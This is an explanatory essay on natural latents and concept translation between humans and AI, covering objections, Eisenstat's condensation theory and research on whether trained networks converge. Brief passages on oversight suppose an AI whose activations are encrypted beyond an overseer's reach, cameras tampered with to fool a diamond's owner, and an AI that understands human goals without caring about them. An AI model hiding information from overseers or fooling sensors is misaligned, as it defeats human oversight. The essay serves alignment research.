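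Another approach is to put a stronger condition on the latent. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) considers a latent over a mixture of several distributions. If one of them has weight α, the latent's redundancy error under that distribution alone is at most 1/α times its error under the mixture. With a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, an error of a billionth of a bit can become a million bits, as happens in the channel. A latent that stays natural when the weights change avoids this, since the bound can use whichever weight is largest. Wentworth has also described a version in which both agents start from a universal prior, which favours data that short computer programs can generate. In that version, the divergence between the agents' priors is simply added to the error.

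Several commenters doubted that the counterexample reveals a defect. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists change their whole picture of the brain, so a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts drastically. Another compared such a shift to a phase change. A third suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, with a latent for each, instead of deriving one latent for the mixture.

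That suggestion works well for the channel. The latent can record whether the channel works and, if it does, what the string is. This latent mediates exactly, and either string determines it almost perfectly because both agents are nearly certain whether the channel works. It is therefore an approximate natural latent for both Alice and Bob, even though they expect it to take very different values. It would be less natural for an agent who thought the two hypotheses equally likely, because neither string alone shows whether the channel works. Even then, the redundancy error would be only 1 bit.

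*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole, but says that the agents make different predictions and so could in principle settle their differences by experiment. In the channel example, one row would be enough, because Alice expects the strings to match and Bob does not. Experiments take much longer when the agents agree about ordinary rows and differ only about rare ones.

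## What the argument offers AI alignment, and the objections

People state goals in terms of their own concepts. Someone who tells an AI to keep a river clean relies on it to have a matching concept of "clean". An overseer who wants to check that the AI is pursuing this goal has to find that concept among its internal variables. The AI might not have the concept at all, because it could predict every measurement of the river using variables unlike any that people use.

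In this setting Alice is the person and Bob is the AI. Suppose that "clean" is a natural latent over water samples from two stretches of the river, that the person and the AI make the same predictions about the samples, and that the AI's latents account for everything the samples have in common. By Theorem 1, the AI's latents then determine whether the river is clean, however strange those latents are.

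### What a translation would and would not provide

The theorem shows that the function exists but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would still have to find out which natural latent each word stands for, and that this is hard. With a neural network, the overseer would have to work out which activations play the role of Bob's latent, then learn the function from cases where people already know the answer.

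The function may also take a lot of computation. Conditional entropy measures whether information is present, not how hard it is to extract. If the AI stored an encrypted copy of one water sample, that copy would mediate between the samples and so determine whether the river is clean, but nobody without the key could work out the answer from it. The theorem does not rule this out, though there is no obvious reason why a trained network would encrypt its own activations.

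A more ordinary problem is that the AI's latent might be an unencrypted copy of a sample. The overseer would then learn from the theorem only that a water sample shows whether the water is clean. A hard disk holding the same data would pass this test, and nobody would say the disk has a concept of cleanliness. The overseer would learn much more if the AI's latent were also natural, because the two latents would then be equivalent. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, but they have not proved this.

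Sharing a concept also doesn't give the AI any reason to care about it. A con artist may understand exactly what his victims want without caring whether they get it. An overseer who found "clean" inside the network would still need a way to make the AI's actions depend on it.

In the comments on the 2025 paper, Wentworth wrote that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to today's language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. He plans to finish a general theory of agency before turning to practice.

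### When the AI predicts better than people

The argument about Alice and Bob assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which is a strange assumption about an AI that people build because it predicts better than they do. Part of the argument holds without this assumption, because Theorem 1 involves only one probability distribution, which can be the AI's. If the human concept is redundant and the AI's latents mediate under that distribution, the translation exists whatever people believe about the data.

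In the two-column spreadsheet, people might think the extra bits A and B are unrelated, while the AI has discovered that they always match. The AI's natural latent is then the pair (S, A). The human latent S is a function of that pair, so the human concept still translates even though the AI has gained a concept that people lack.

Better prediction weakens the guarantee more when it shows that a human concept was mistaken. People treated jade as one mineral until nineteenth-century chemists showed that it was two. If the AI knows that the two copies of S disagree in 10% of rows, one copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the guarantee for a one-bit concept becomes very weak.

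A commenter on the 2025 paper used this asymmetry to propose a method of oversight. The person and the AI start with the same predictions about some future observables. The method requires only that the human's latent be redundant and that the AI's latent mediate. The AI gathers evidence about the observables, and people read the variable they care about from its updated latent without having to see the observables.

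Wentworth agreed that this follows, but warned that he would expect small disagreements to cause trouble in such updates, as they do with tiny mixtures. In the noisy spreadsheet, for example, the copies of S disagree in only 0.5% of rows. Now suppose the AI receives a warning that occurs in 1% of rows, including every row where the copies disagree. After the warning, the copies disagree half the time, and neither gives any information about the other. The concept was almost perfectly redundant before the warning, but it fails in the situation where an overseer might most want to use it.

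The commenter also pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not settle. If two cameras watch a diamond in a vault, the owner cares whether the diamond is there, but the redundant variable is the picture that both feeds show. If someone tampers with both cameras in the same way, that picture no longer indicates whether the diamond is there.

### Too many concepts, and concepts in no single part

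Another objection is that the conditions pick out too many variables. A commenter on the 2024 post argued that real agents have endless layers of latents, most of them as unimportant as an obscure species of microbe, and that alignment requires ignoring nearly all of them. Wentworth replied that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. The common features of cats are spread over all the world's cats, whereas one cat's genome is spread only over that cat's cells. The common features are therefore more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent has reason to expect to meet that cat.

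The commenter was not persuaded. A mouse needs to avoid every cat it meets, but what matters most about cats to the rest of the world may be their total effect on wildlife, which is not a feature that individual cats share. Wentworth's answer is a reasonable default for guessing which concepts another agent will have. But an overseer needs the concepts that people value, and how widely a concept is spread is little evidence of its value.

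Robert Adragna raised a sharper version of the problem. A group of only 20 dogs has more than a million subsets, and each subset has its own natural latent. The three-legged grey dogs, for example, share those two properties as well as the general features of dogs. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows only one natural latent for any given set of observables. But picking out a concept then depends largely on the choice of observables.

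Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a related doubt in March 2023, nine months before Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents. Reviewing Wentworth's earlier work, he shared its aims but called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". The theorem he examined held only for infinitely many variables, and its limit did not match the behaviour of large finite cases. Soares objected that nothing could therefore be learned from it about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. The later theorems answer this complaint, because they need only two observables and have explicit error bounds. He also worried that defining "window" by the information all the other windows give about one window requires already knowing which things are windows, and this objection still has some force.

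Some concepts also can't be identified from any single part of a system. Another commenter observed that no atom in a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, because the same atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. Larger chunks help, especially if they contain DNA, but not always. In a precisely engineered nanomachine, the position of one arm might be consistent with either mining or travelling, so only the arrangement of all the parts shows what the machine is doing.

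Wentworth called the choice of redundancy condition an active topic of research. Strong redundancy requires every single part to reveal the concept, which is too strict because one atom does not reveal a dog. Weak redundancy only requires that the concept can be recovered when any one part is missing, but a dog remains recognisable with far more than one atom missing. Wentworth suggested an intermediate condition, that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the concept. However, a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the parts reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. Wentworth hoped to exclude such codes by limiting how much information each part can hold, because he believed that they need parts with enormous amounts of information. But Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme can encode a message this way across a million parts with only about 20 bits in each, so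 the limit would have to be very strict.

The commenter also suggested using video, where every frame shows the dog, though this seemed to avoid the problem. The commenter's other suggestion was to build concepts in layers, with molecules defined over atoms and larger structures over molecules. Neither suggestion has yet led to a theorem like the one for two observables.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, replaces the single latent with many smaller ones. Each latent has a label that lists the observables it helps to explain. Any subset of the observables can have a latent, but most don't need one.

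Suppose a house has four sensors, two in the kitchen and two in the bedroom. Each records one bit for the weather (S), which all four share, one for its room (K for the kitchen or M for the bedroom), and one of private noise. S alone is not a natural latent over the four sensors, because the two kitchen sensors are still correlated through K given S. The bundle (S, K, M) satisfies mediation and weak redundancy, but it mixes three separate facts. Condensation keeps them separate by assigning S to all four sensors, K to the kitchen pair, M to the bedroom pair, and each noise bit to its own sensor.

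Eisenstat scores such a scheme on any set of observables by adding up the information in all the latents that contribute to them, counting for each latent only what it adds to the broader latents above it. The total is never less than the entropy of the observables. If the two are equal for every set, the condensation is perfect. In the house, the latents behind one kitchen sensor contain 3 bits, which matches the sensor's entropy. If a single latent held the whole bundle, the total for that sensor would be 4 bits, because it would include the irrelevant M.

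Two agents with perfect condensations of the same observables can translate each latent, provided they also use the broader latents above it. For example, Bob might store K xor S instead of K. Alice's K is then a function of that bit and Bob's copy of S together, but not of the bit alone.

In March 2026 Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how natural latents relate to condensation. They turn a strong natural latent into a condensation, with at most about twice the error, by placing it at the top, where it contributes to every observable, and giving each observable a private latent for the rest. Since nothing lies above the top latent, Eisenstat's agreement theorem implies that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations. Conversely, all the latents in a condensation that contribute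 to more than one observable together form a weak natural latent, which in the house example is the bundle (S, K, M).

Condensation provides a translation that is more useful to overseers, who will usually want one fact rather than a bundle. It does not solve the problem of the dog's atoms, because a perfect condensation requires every observable to reveal all the latents that contribute to it. The three columns linked by xor have no perfect condensation. Like the theorems on natural latents, the theory also does not account for how much computation is needed.

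Eisenstat's 2026 list of open problems, *Research directions in condensation*, includes the need for less artificial examples. In his worked case, each observation is the sum of the rolls of several biased dice. Visual scenes are harder because a tree and one of its branches should have separate latents, but if the branch makes up much of the tree, nobody can estimate the tree's shape well without looking at the branch. For a random walk, two reasonable ways of dividing up the path don't match one to one, although each latent in one scheme is nearly determined by a few latents in the other.

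### Whether trained networks share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell treat convergence between minds as an observed fact that needs explaining. Part of their evidence is a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to its picture and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models.

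This overlap shrinks as the collection grows. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pairs in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the average overlap fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language also remained stable when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

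The models therefore seem to share broad categories but not fine detail. Koepke and colleagues compared how the models arrange whole categories relative to one another on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Vision and language models had a correlation of 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Longer captions improved the overall match, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. The researchers also tested 55 language models. Recent models no longer follow the upward trend of 2024 on reasoning benchmarks, though the trend partly continues on the ordinary language-prediction benchmarks that Huh and colleagues used.

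These results don't contradict the argument about Alice and Bob, because a vision model and a language model predict different observables, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In any case, a natural latent between a picture and its caption would contain only information found in both, which usually excludes the exact pose of a car. The results do count against a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the kind of data hardly matters. Models trained on the same kind of data are closer to the theorem's setting, and they agree much better.

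Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of overall similarity give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and that these scores rise with network width. Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers raises the scores further for deep networks, which have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pictures and captions, measured the similarity produced by chance, and rescaled the real scores accordingly.

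Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between overall similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues replied that even this result is about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way the correction handles the best-matching layers can itself remove the overall trend, so whether networks converge globally remains an open question.

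Some of the similarity may come from the design of the networks rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. On one standard measure of similarity, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the networks less alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to.

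The training method may matter as well. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang analysed a simplified linear network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small, noisy steps. They proved that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, end up with the same representation in every layer, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, and the proof suggests at least six ways it can fail.

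If something similar holds for real networks, training rules out many of the strange latents that Bob may use in the worst-case argument. Alice might then be able to translate concepts that are not natural latents. But the convergence would come partly from the training method, so an AI built differently might not share it.

Literature searches in late 2026 found no study that directly tests the natural latent conditions in a trained network. To run such a test, a researcher would have to choose two observables that the network predicts and a set of its activations, then measure how much the observables still depend on each other once the activations are known, and how well each observable alone predicts the activations. Scores of how similarly two networks represent the same pictures cannot replace these measurements. Two networks can arrange the pictures very differently even though each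 one's activations determine the other's. They can also place mostly the same pictures near each other while one network lacks a distinction that an overseer needs.
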